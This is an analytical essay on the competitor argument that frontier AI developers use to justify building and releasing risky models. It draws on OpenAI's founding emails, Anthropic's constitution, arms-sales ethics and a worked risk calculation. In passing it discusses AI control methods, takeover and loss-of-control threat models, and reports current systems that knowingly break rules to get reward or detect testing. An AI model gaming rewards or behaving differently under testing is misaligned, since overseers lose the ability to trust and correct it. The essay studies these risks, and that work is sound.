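# "If we don't build it, someone less careful will": strategy and motivated reasoning among AI developers

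## The argument and the decisions it is used to justify

The competitor argument is that a developer should build or release a risky AI system because a less careful developer would otherwise do so. OpenAI's founders were already making this argument in 2015, when they started the company. It gives a reason why several leaders of frontier developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) build AI even though they believe it could do catastrophic harm.

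Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state the argument briefly in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes the values it wants its models to have. They grant that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and call Anthropic's decision to develop it a "calculated bet". They reason that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. That may be good strategy, but it would also be a convenient belief for people who wanted to build AI for money or glory. Much of the difficulty in judging the argument is that both can be true.

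### Which decision, and which rival

Developers use the argument to justify founding a company, training stronger models, and releasing a particular model, and each use depends on different facts. When people found a company, they compare a field that includes them with one that does not, and no model exists yet for anyone to test. When they keep training stronger models, they claim that a careful developer loses its influence if it falls behind. OpenAI made that claim in its 2018 Charter, writing that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough and that the company had to be at the cutting edge. When they release a particular model, they compare customers having access to it with those customers using a rival's model instead.

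Someone can think Anthropic's founders were right to start the company and still think it should hold back a given model. In practice, money links the two decisions. Askell and colleagues write that Claude, Anthropic's model, is central to the company's commercial success, and that this success is central to its mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to release models regardless of what a particular rival is about to do.

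The rival also varies between another company and another country, usually China. *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in Time, notes how loosely people use "we" when they say that "we" must sprint ahead. They can mean Western researchers in general or the staff of a single laboratory. The two kinds of rival call for different remedies. An American law can bind two American companies at once, so that neither has to fear the other will overtake it. It does not bind a laboratory in China, so the options there are a treaty, export controls or staying ahead. A foreign government may also steal a developer's work, and building more gives it more to steal.

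### From OpenAI's founding emails to Anthropic

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator. He gave no reason for thinking that Google would be careless. The email is in Habryka's *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* (2024), a compilation of messages that became public largely through Musk's later lawsuit.

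Musk has supplied one since. Testifying in the lawsuit in April 2026, he said that conversations with Google's co-founder Larry Page had persuaded him of the need for a nonprofit laboratory, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. He said Google had all the money, computers and talent, and there was "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His testimony is weaker evidence of what the founders believed than the emails they wrote at the time, because he gave it eleven years later while suing his co-founder. The emails are slanted too, since they surfaced in a court fight and each side had reasons to publish the ones it did.

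The founders heard early on that their plan might backfire. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent told Musk that OpenAI's policy of giving its work away might increase the danger to the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, answered that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was good for recruitment.

They also show how much the rival worried Musk. That February he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he told his colleagues to raise their pay offers. A few days earlier he had told them it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." This is sensible advice for running a business, but it biases the competitor argument, which gets stronger the closer the rival seems to be.

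By 2017 the founders were applying the argument to ever larger models. OpenAI (2024) published a July 2017 email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its public reply to the lawsuit. In the email, Sutskever listed what it would take to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The first item was having the best AI results each year. Another was going from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible. Sutskever thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

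Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course." Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. If China will take whatever OpenAI makes, making more of it faster would not obviously help, though a government project might be better guarded. A redaction hides part of Brockman's reasoning.

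In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it, typically once the project had better-than-even odds of succeeding within two years. The promise follows from the argument, since a developer that competes only because its rival is careless has no reason to compete with a careful one. Developers who use the argument do not always draw this conclusion. OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles does not include the promise, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026).

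Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, and at first they gave a different reason for building large models. When Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, it described its research aims and named no rival. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the siblings who lead the company called it a "focused research bet". They argued that safety researchers need to study large models because these have safety problems that small ones lack. Dario Amodei added that Anthropic should not race ahead or build far bigger models than others were building. OpenAI made a similar point in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

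This reason for staying near the frontier would hold even if every rival were scrupulous, so it differs from the bet in Anthropic's constitution. The company's founders may have believed in that bet from the start but seen no place for it in a funding notice, or it may have come to matter more once they had products to sell. The early documents are consistent with both explanations.

### How a developer decides on a release

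OpenAI's founders expected to face decisions about dangerous technology, and in November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might compromise the safety of humanity. Frontier developers now have a more elaborate routine. The details vary by company, but it runs roughly as follows.

Staff test what the model can do, looking above all for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which tests and safeguards its models need as they become more capable. If the model is capable enough to need more safeguards, engineers train it to refuse certain requests, filter its answers and guard it more closely against theft. Other people try to defeat those safeguards.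 Someone then writes an assessment of the remaining risk, and senior executives decide whether to release the model to everyone, offer it to selected customers, delay it or keep it inside the company.

The decision to go ahead depends on two quantities, though developers rarely put a number on either. The risk estimate is how likely the developer thinks its model is to cause serious harm. The risk tolerance is the highest risk estimate at which the developer will still go ahead. A rival's plans may be a reason to tolerate more risk, but they are not evidence that the developer's own model is safe.

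Tests rarely settle the estimate of how dangerous a model is, because people can ask it anything in any wording and nobody can try every possibility. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei gave the example that hundreds of people might talk to a model for days before one of them thought to ask about cricket, and until then its makers would not know what it would answer. The same holds for dangerous subjects. A model might refuse to help rob a bank but agree if the user says that the robber is a character in a video game. So when a model fails to do something dangerous in a test, it may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have found a prompt that works.

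Earlier models are also an uncertain guide to later ones. Amodei described how a model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got 70 or 80 percent of the sums right. Over the same range, the models' overall ability to predict text had improved smoothly.

Testing can miss rare failures that would still occur often in a widely used model. If testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the trials resemble real use. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 30,000 times a day.

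Adding safeguards helps, but it is hard to know how much. Amodei gave the example of two methods that each catch 90 percent of the bad things a model does. Together they miss 1 percent if their misses are unrelated, but 10 percent if they miss the same things. The estimate changes tenfold depending on an assumption that the developer may have little means of checking. Askell and colleagues concede that training is far from perfect and that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. A hopeful executive and a wary one can each find support in the same evidence.

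Developers can also count marginal risk instead of absolute risk. Absolute risk is the risk that a developer's own models pose, whatever others do, and marginal risk is what those models add to the risk from other developers' models. Suppose a new model can guide an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a rival already sells a model that does it just as well. The new model's absolute risk may be high while its marginal risk is close to zero. If five developers sell such models, each can point to the other four and truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though together they make the procedure available to anyone who asks. Developers who make the competitor argument usually go further and claim that a careful developer makes the world safer by going ahead, because it draws customers or influence away from a careless one.

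### Soundness and motive

Motivated reasoning means letting the conclusion one wants shape how one weighs the evidence, usually without noticing. A rationalization is a justification that did not lead to the decision it is given for, or that hides what did. Motivated reasoners are normally sincere. People who rationalize may be sincere too, but some know they are doing it.

The OpenAI emails contain an unusually frank admission of motivated reasoning. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said this was why they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI, since their equity seemed good enough. Because the letter was part of the negotiation, the admission may have been meant to win trust.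 If so, it failed, and Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. The motivated reasoning they describe is easy to miss from outside because it led them to avoid a hard question rather than adopt a false belief about AI.

Their confession does not settle whether the plan was a good one. People can reach a conclusion because they want it and still be right. A reader commenting on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* guessed that, without his worry about Page, Musk would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead, because people like Musk and Altman tend to believe they can do the most important thing better than anyone else. The reader added that people who think this way are sometimes right in the particular case.

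The argument's soundness and the developer's motive need separate tests. Soundness depends on whether the rival is real, close and less careful, and on how much of the rival's risk disappears if the careful developer goes ahead. Judging motive requires knowing what the developer would have done if those facts had been different. In OpenAI's early emails, the threat is Google in 2015 and China by the summer of 2017, but the advice to raise more money and build faster stays much the same. It is fair to suspect rationalization here, though a company that really did have several rivals would have left the same record.

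The founders of these companies tried to limit the influence of financial incentives on their decisions. In June 2015 Altman proposed that researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, to remove some of the conflict of interest. OpenAI later described a cap on its shareholders' returns, meant to keep it from deploying something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit. Daniela Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, would largely protect it from shareholder lawsuits if it held back a model it thought unsafe. The sums have grown since then. In September 2026 Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that even if their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down, the market's reaction would put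 strong pressure on them not to.

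## The argument's premises and the objections to each

Whatever moves the people who use it, the competitor argument rests on five claims that a reader can examine one at a time:

1. Someone will build the system anyway, at about the same time.
2. Whoever builds it instead will be less careful.
3. A careful developer at the frontier makes AI safer, through its research, its example and its influence on law.
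4. Its taking part does not speed up the field enough to cancel that gain.
5. It has no better option, such as an agreement with its rivals, regulation, or safety research away from the frontier.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the outcome is at least as good if the developer goes ahead as if it doesn't. They leave open the moral question of whether that makes it right to go ahead, which philosophers were debating about weapons decades before OpenAI existed.

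Most of the published debate is about countries. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant much of what supporters of a national race believe, but argue that racing would harm even the likely winner. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain more fully how such a race could lead to war. Only parts of their case apply to companies, because companies differ from countries.

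### Someone will build it anyway

If one company stopped trying to build AGI, others would carry on, because many are trying and they learn quickly from one another. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued for less talk of a race with China but conceded that Chinese laboratories were probably close to parity in knowing how to make the best models. Methods leak, and Meta was then giving away the weights (parameters) of models near the frontier, which let anyone who had them run the models. Both papers against racing accept that better algorithms will eventually let people build very powerful AI without giant data centres.

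"At about the same time" is the harder part of the premise to defend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, since followers can steal a leader's weights or train their own models on its outputs (distillation). They use this to argue that nobody is likely to keep a large lead. But it also means that followers depend partly on the leader and would probably slow down if the leader stopped. So the premise is more likely to hold for a developer in the middle of the field than for the leader.

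A rival's plans can also change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, because racing would persuade them that they must race too or be dominated. Werner describes a loop in which American talk of a winner-take-all contest pushes China to speed up, and China's progress then seems to justify the talk.

A defender can reply that companies have their own reasons to build AI, above all money, and that no single firm's restraint would change their minds. That seems right for a firm joining a crowded field, but less so for OpenAI, whose founders set out to get ahead of Google in 2015, when far fewer groups were competing. Their use of the competitor argument helped to produce both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, and developers now worry about both as competitors.

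### The rival is less careful

The best reason to expect a careless replacement is that if everyone who takes the danger seriously declines to build AI, only those who don't will be left to build it. Rendall and colleagues report that people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of the 72 programmes, and they think developers who disregard safety may reach superintelligence first because doing so saves time. They also mention the "unilateralist's curse", which is that when many actors can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody.

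The obvious objection is that rival laboratories call one another less careful. Musk said this about Google, and Anthropic's constitution implies it about the field in general. If each of five developers believes it is more careful than the other four, at least four are wrong.

The argument requires only that a developer be more careful than whoever would gain from its absence. This premise is too easy to satisfy, because every developer except the most reckless can truthfully point to someone less careful. The argument's strength depends on who would actually gain and how much less careful they are.

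*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis on choosing a career, criticised comparing a person with a single replacement. The replacement leaves another job, somebody else fills that one, and so on. Similarly, if a careful AI company closed, its customers would scatter among several rivals. Its researchers would take jobs at those rivals too, and might make them more careful. So the right comparison is between the whole field with and without the company.

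When the rival is a country, "less careful" often refers to what it would do with AI it controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is a leading defence of an American race, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. But a government can have terrible aims and still be careful not to lose control of its AI, or mean well and be sloppy about it. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

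A defender could answer that American laboratories do the training, regardless of the government's views, and that courts and voters can hold them to account. This is reasonable as long as those checks survive, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in the United States.

### A careful developer at the frontier makes AI safer

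Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the research case for staying at the frontier before they argue against it. One part is the Amodeis' point that safety researchers need strong models to study. Another is that strong systems can do safety research themselves. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher of about human level and use it to align more powerful AI, which means making that AI act as its designers intend. Such promises can fail, though. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the plan in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the fifth of the company's computing power it had promised.

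Companies can add that others copy their safety practices. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so it is hard to say how much of this was imitation.

The main objection draws on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution. In the model, a developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the range stays above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, and testing measures both levels. The developer also needs what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to stop when the frontier is about to exceed the range.

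Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that testing loses much of its value without restraint, because there is little use in learning that a model is unsafe if nobody can hold it back. They say the same of AI control, a set of methods for getting safe work out of a model that may be untrustworthy, because these methods work only up to some level of capability. This is a problem for anyone who uses the competitor argument to justify every release. A developer that always has a reason to go ahead has no restraint, so much of the research that justified its presence at the frontier loses much of its value.

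Aschenbrenner has the best published answer to this, which is that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A developer a year ahead can stop for six months to work on safety and still be in front. He wanted the United States to build such a lead, spend part of it on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and then use its position to set up an international safety regime.

The plan works only if the lead is real and somebody chooses to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be large. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced governments. A government that steals a model's weights can quickly erase much of the lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would choose to use its lead. They add that the plan assumes China would neither attack first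 nor refuse the terms it was offered. On a smaller scale, a company would also be tempted not to use its lead, since pausing costs it money and its rival could catch up.

Technical research also addresses only some of what could go wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean something as bad as 100 million deaths:

- misaligned AI takes over
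- a small group uses obedient AI to seize power
- one country attacks another to stop it from getting AGI first
- a series of smaller disruptions ends in social collapse
- people gradually hand control to AI because their competitors are doing so

Alignment alone would remove only the first of these, although aligned AI might help with the others. The rest need treaties, laws and institutions, which a frontier company can influence but can't produce through research.

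That influence may not favour safety either. OpenAI has opposed some rules, such as those on training with copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. Werner thinks laboratories began talking about China partly to avoid unwanted regulation and win government support. So a company has to show both that legislators listen to it and what it asked them for.

### Taking part does not speed up the field too much

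A careful company is only one of several, and much of its staff, money and computing power might otherwise have gone to a rival. It can also try to follow the frontier instead of pushing it, which Dario Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should do. Some people would add that speed has benefits, since AI that helps cure diseases saves more lives if it arrives sooner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that if racing doubles the pace of AI progress, each generation of models lasts half as long before the next one replaces it. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation and use it for safety work, so they reach every new level of capability having made less safety progress than they would have without racing.

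The same reasoning works for smaller effects. If a company's entry shortens the time between generations by 20 percent, safety research has to go 25 percent faster to get the same amount done. A defender might find this encouraging, because so few people work on AI safety that one company that takes it seriously could plausibly raise the total by more than a quarter.

Adding researchers doesn't speed up social responses such as legislation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that laws, public debate and cultural change take time, especially in democracies, and that racing encourages secrecy, which leaves the public with less information to debate. A company could make up for lost time in technical research and still leave governments further behind.

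This premise is also in tension with the one about influence. A company important enough to set an example for the industry and get a hearing from legislators is probably important enough to make its rivals hurry. Its best defence is that influence and acceleration come from different activities. Publishing a good safety test doesn't put much pressure on rivals, whereas launching a better product does. A developer could therefore publish many safety tests and launch fewer products, but it would give up revenue that the companies say they need to stay at the frontier.

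### There is no better option

The alternatives all have weaknesses. A unilateral pause leaves rivals free to continue, national laws don't bind foreign laboratories, and treaties require trust or a way to check compliance. Safety researchers outside the companies often can't get full access to the strongest models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation is still the better choice, at least for countries. They define a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others do. The case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would give a country the power to dominate the world, national security depends on who gets that power, and some other country is racing or likely to.

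They then present the decision as a game between two countries and revise the payoffs as their argument proceeds. Higher payoffs are better for the country making the choice.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
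| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Counting the dangers makes a mutual race worse without changing either country's best choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its opponent races. The bottom row is the only one in which holding back is the better reply to an opponent who also holds back. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on cooperation being both possible and valuable.

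Even in the bottom row, racing is the better reply to an opponent who is certain to race. If the payoffs were exact, a country should hold back as long as it put the chance of its opponent racing below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against treating the payoffs as exact, since they mean only the order of the numbers to matter. They take no stand on how to respond to an opponent who will race no matter what, and say that no real country is in that position. They also leave aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case.

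The cooperation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have in mind includes agreed safety tests, monitoring of dangerous capabilities and perhaps a joint decision not to build AGI yet. Inspectors could check compliance partly by watching large data centres, which are hard to hide, and sanctions could punish cheating. They also consider a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could also end in missile strikes on data centres, and they don't know whether to recommend it.

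Rendall and colleagues argue that if cooperation fails, a country that races may lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. They worry that governments will let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. They point out that nobody can count AI systems the way inspectors count missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. They doubt that China or the United States would attack the other's data centres today, partly because both have nuclear weapons and partly because officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction. The danger of an attack would grow if one country's AI were visibly improving itself.

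The risk of losing control of AI matters most for the competitor argument. Rendall and colleagues cite current systems that knowingly break rules to get reward, and others that can often tell when someone is testing them. A race would leave less time to fix such problems. If the winner can't control its AI, it makes little difference whether the winner was the more careful competitor.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing at all. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd for a country in a race. But they claim only that China doesn't appear to be racing in public. Outsiders might not see a secret programme, so this evidence makes a race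 less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Their most modest proposal, that countries share what they learn about alignment, may be the most useful one for companies. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A safety laboratory could likewise publish its methods without building the strongest models, provided it could develop good methods without them.

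The claim that there is "no better option" is weaker when OpenAI makes it about Anthropic than when either makes it about China, because one law can bind all companies in the same country. Still, a company has to decide what to do before such a law exists, and it can take part in AI development while campaigning for one. The best defence of careful participation is therefore that it is the least bad choice until binding rules are in place, and a company that believes this should want those rules.

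### From "no worse" to "permitted"

The argument also assumes that if all this works out in the developer's favour, the developer may go ahead. Politicians often make the same assumption when they defend arms sales. In July 2002 Tony Blair said that if Britain closed its defence industry, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", according to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), the political theorist James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that a sale is permissible because its victims are no worse off than they would have been without it. He replies that they often are worse off. A sale can also do harm through what it expresses, and that harm adds to whatever other suppliers do instead of replacing it.

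But the excuse is sometimes true. Human rights campaigners pressed the Canadian oil company Talisman to leave Sudan, where oil money was paying for a civil war. Talisman sold its stake to an Indian company that was less susceptible to such pressure.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). He gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, truthfully, that somebody else would otherwise do it. The excuse is suspicious because it covers almost anything, since there will always be someone willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet Glover thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the excuse hard to refute.

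Glover answers by considering more of the consequences. A scientist who turns down a job in weapons research could do something useful instead. Refusing on principle might slightly lower the field's standing among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep lying, and may start lying in the rest of life too. Glover also describes spirals, in which small choices reinforce one another, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. AI investment could work the same way, with each new developer giving the next one a stronger reason to join.

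Glover treats harms that add up from small amounts as a separate case. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, then start to feel guilty. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls. No bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. His argument is a good reply to five developers who each say that their marginal risk is close to zero, if the danger grows with every model they release. It works less well if a single dangerous model is enough for a disaster and one is already on sale.

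He admits that the extra consequences won't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes nearly the same situation. George is a chemist in poor health with young children, and his family is under strain because his wife has to work. He opposes chemical warfare, but an older colleague offers him a job researching it and tells him that the likely replacement would pursue the work more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much good or harm results, would tell George to accept. Williams doubts that this is right because he thinks it leaves out the idea, which he connects with integrity, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do rather than for what other people do.

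Williams is also wary of using remote side effects to defend the respectable answer. Some of these effects are so implausible, he says, that people would hardly accept them if they didn't support the conclusion they wanted. That warning applies both to an AI developer's claims about its future influence and to a critic's claims about the harm the developer does by example. Williams adds that George isn't a public enough figure to set a precedent. The head of a frontier developer is public enough, so the side effects that Glover describes deserve more weight in that case than in George's.

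Glover replies to Williams that keeping one's hands clean can be self-indulgent if other people suffer for it. He argues that we may admire someone who refuses and still think the refusal was the wrong decision. But he also considers the worry that most people aren't subtle enough to be trusted with this way of thinking and would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior", as Pomona College's teaching notes on his paper, *Making No Difference* (2021), put it. One of Glover's answers is that a person could hold the view in secret, but companies that print the competitor argument in their public documents can't do this.

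A more recent arms-sales case comes closest to what AI developers claim, because the supplier says it is better than its replacement. In *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, Christensen discusses Britain's sale of weapons to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. Jeremy Hunt, a former foreign secretary, argued in 2019 that halting exports would "surrender our influence" over how the Saudis fought. Christensen considers three possible outcomes if Britain stopped. Another supplier might step in and gain similar influence, the Saudis might have no new supplier and fight as they pleased, or they might be unable to fight as brutally as before. Hunt's argument fails in the third case, which opponents of the sales tend to assume would occur.

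Christensen allows that replacing a worse supplier could be justified in other circumstances. He concludes that Britain's sales were not justified, because Britain had not plausibly used its influence to do enough good to offset the harm. By the same standard, an AI developer that says its place at the frontier gives it influence should be able to name safeguards or laws that would not exist without that influence.

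George's case also differs from an AI company's because the laboratory has only one job to fill, so if George takes it, the zealot doesn't. The AI industry has no fixed number of places, and OpenAI did not leave when Anthropic arrived. A careful developer can therefore take credit only for displacement, the share of a rival's risk that disappears because the careful developer went ahead. If displacement is small, the careful developer adds its own risk while most of the rival's remains. Displacement therefore plays a large part in the worked release decision.

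### What evidence would bear on each premise

All five premises are at least partly empirical, but some include value judgments. People can agree on how much a company speeds up the field and still disagree about whether its safety research is worth that much lost time. Who counts as "less careful" depends on whether one worries more about accidents, misuse or dictatorship. Whether a better outcome makes an act permissible is a moral question that measurement cannot settle.

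| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it anyway | Rivals reach the same capabilities within months by their own work | Rivals get there by distilling or stealing the leader's models, or slow down when the leader does |
| The rival is less careful | Outside testers find weaker safeguards at the companies that would gain the customers | Customers and staff would mostly go to developers that are just as careful |
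| Being at the frontier makes AI safer | Rivals adopt safety methods that researchers could develop only on the strongest models | Outsiders get the same results with weaker models, or the company lobbies against binding rules |
| Taking part does not speed up the field too much | Rivals' spending and release dates stay the same after the company's launches | Rivals bring releases forward or raise more money in response |
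| There is no better option | Serious attempts at agreement fail, or inspectors can't detect cheating in trials | Rivals accept joint limits, or a government binds them all |

Nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic, so most of this evidence will be indirect. One of the better opportunities comes when a developer holds back a finished model, because researchers can then see whether a rival releases something comparable, how soon, and whether its safeguards are any worse. The developer's own records would also help, especially pre-launch messages about what rivals were expected to do and surveys of which product its customers would otherwise have used.

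## A worked release decision: what a rival changes and what it does not

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and must either release it or hold it back, while a rival works on something similar. Four numbers are enough to show when the competitor argument supports a release:

- **r** is the chance that the developer's own model causes a catastrophe if the developer releases it.
- **q** is the chance that the rival's model causes one if the rival builds it.
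- **s** is the chance that the rival builds its model if the developer holds back.
- **d** is displacement, the share of the rival's risk that releasing removes.

If the developer holds back, the only danger comes from the rival, so the risk is s × q. If it releases, the world escapes only if neither model causes a catastrophe. The developer's model causes none with probability 1 − r. Displacement cuts the rival's risk to s × q × (1 − d). The risk from releasing is therefore:

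1 − (1 − r) × (1 − s × q × (1 − d))

In the main example r is 6 percent, q is 10 percent, and the rival is certain to build (s = 1). These figures are illustrative, and other industries would consider them far too high. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that American aviation guidance allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. But people who model AI races often use larger figures than the example does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a range of 25 to 75 percent for the chance that an all-out race ends in catastrophe.

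### Being safer than the rival is not enough

Holding back leaves a risk of 10 percent. Releasing with no displacement raises it to 15.4 percent, even though the developer's model is the safer of the two, because there are then two dangerous models instead of one. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the same point about laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. If one laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, a second, equally sloppy laboratory can't excuse itself by pointing to the first, because adding it would raise the chance of a pandemic over a year from about 11 percent to about 21 percent.

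For releasing to be no worse than holding back, displacement has to reach about 57 percent, which would cut the rival's risk from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent. In general, the break-even displacement is the odds of r divided by the odds of s × q:

d = [r ÷ (1 − r)] ÷ [s × q ÷ (1 − s × q)]

When the risks are small, this is roughly r / (s × q), so a model half as dangerous as the rival's has to remove about half of the rival's risk.

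| Assumptions | Risk if it holds back | Risk if it releases, no displacement | Displacement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 6%, q = 10%, s = 1 | 10% | 15.4% | 57% |
| r put at 2% | 10% | 11.8% | 18% |
| q put at 20% | 20% | 24.8% | 26% |
| r put at 2% and q at 20% | 20% | 21.6% | 8% |
| s = 0.5 | 5% | 10.7% | Impossible |

The answer depends heavily on estimates that a developer's incentives can bias. Suppose r is really 6 percent but the developer puts it at 2 percent, and displacement is 30 percent. The developer will think that releasing cuts the risk from 10 percent to 8.9 percent, when releasing raises it to 12.6 percent. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. Both errors favour release, and together they lower the break-even displacement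 from 57 percent to 8 percent.

If the rival has only an even chance of building its model, holding back carries a 5 percent risk. Releasing would carry a 6 percent risk even if it removed the rival's risk entirely, so no amount of displacement would make releasing the safer choice. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether someone else really would build the model anyway.

Displacement also varies with the kind of harm. Some accidents, such as bad medical advice, become more common as more people use a model, so a careful developer that wins half of a rival's customers might prevent nearly half of the rival's accidents. But someone who wants help with a weapon can look for whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a developer could win most of the market and displace hardly any of this risk. Loss of control may be just as hard to displace if a single escaped model is enough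 to cause it, although taking a rival's revenue could slow work on its next model.

The formula treats the two models' failures as independent, which probably overstates the risk that release adds. *marginal risk is bs* concedes that developers use similar technology, so if one model turns out to be uncontrollable, the others may be too. If the developer's model would cause a catastrophe only where the rival's would cause one anyway, the risk is 10 percent whether the developer releases or not, and any displacement makes releasing the better choice. Misuse can come close to this case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of an open model as minimal if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Williams and colleagues reply that criminals may not know about the riskier model, may find it awkward to switch to, or may get more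 out of using two models together.

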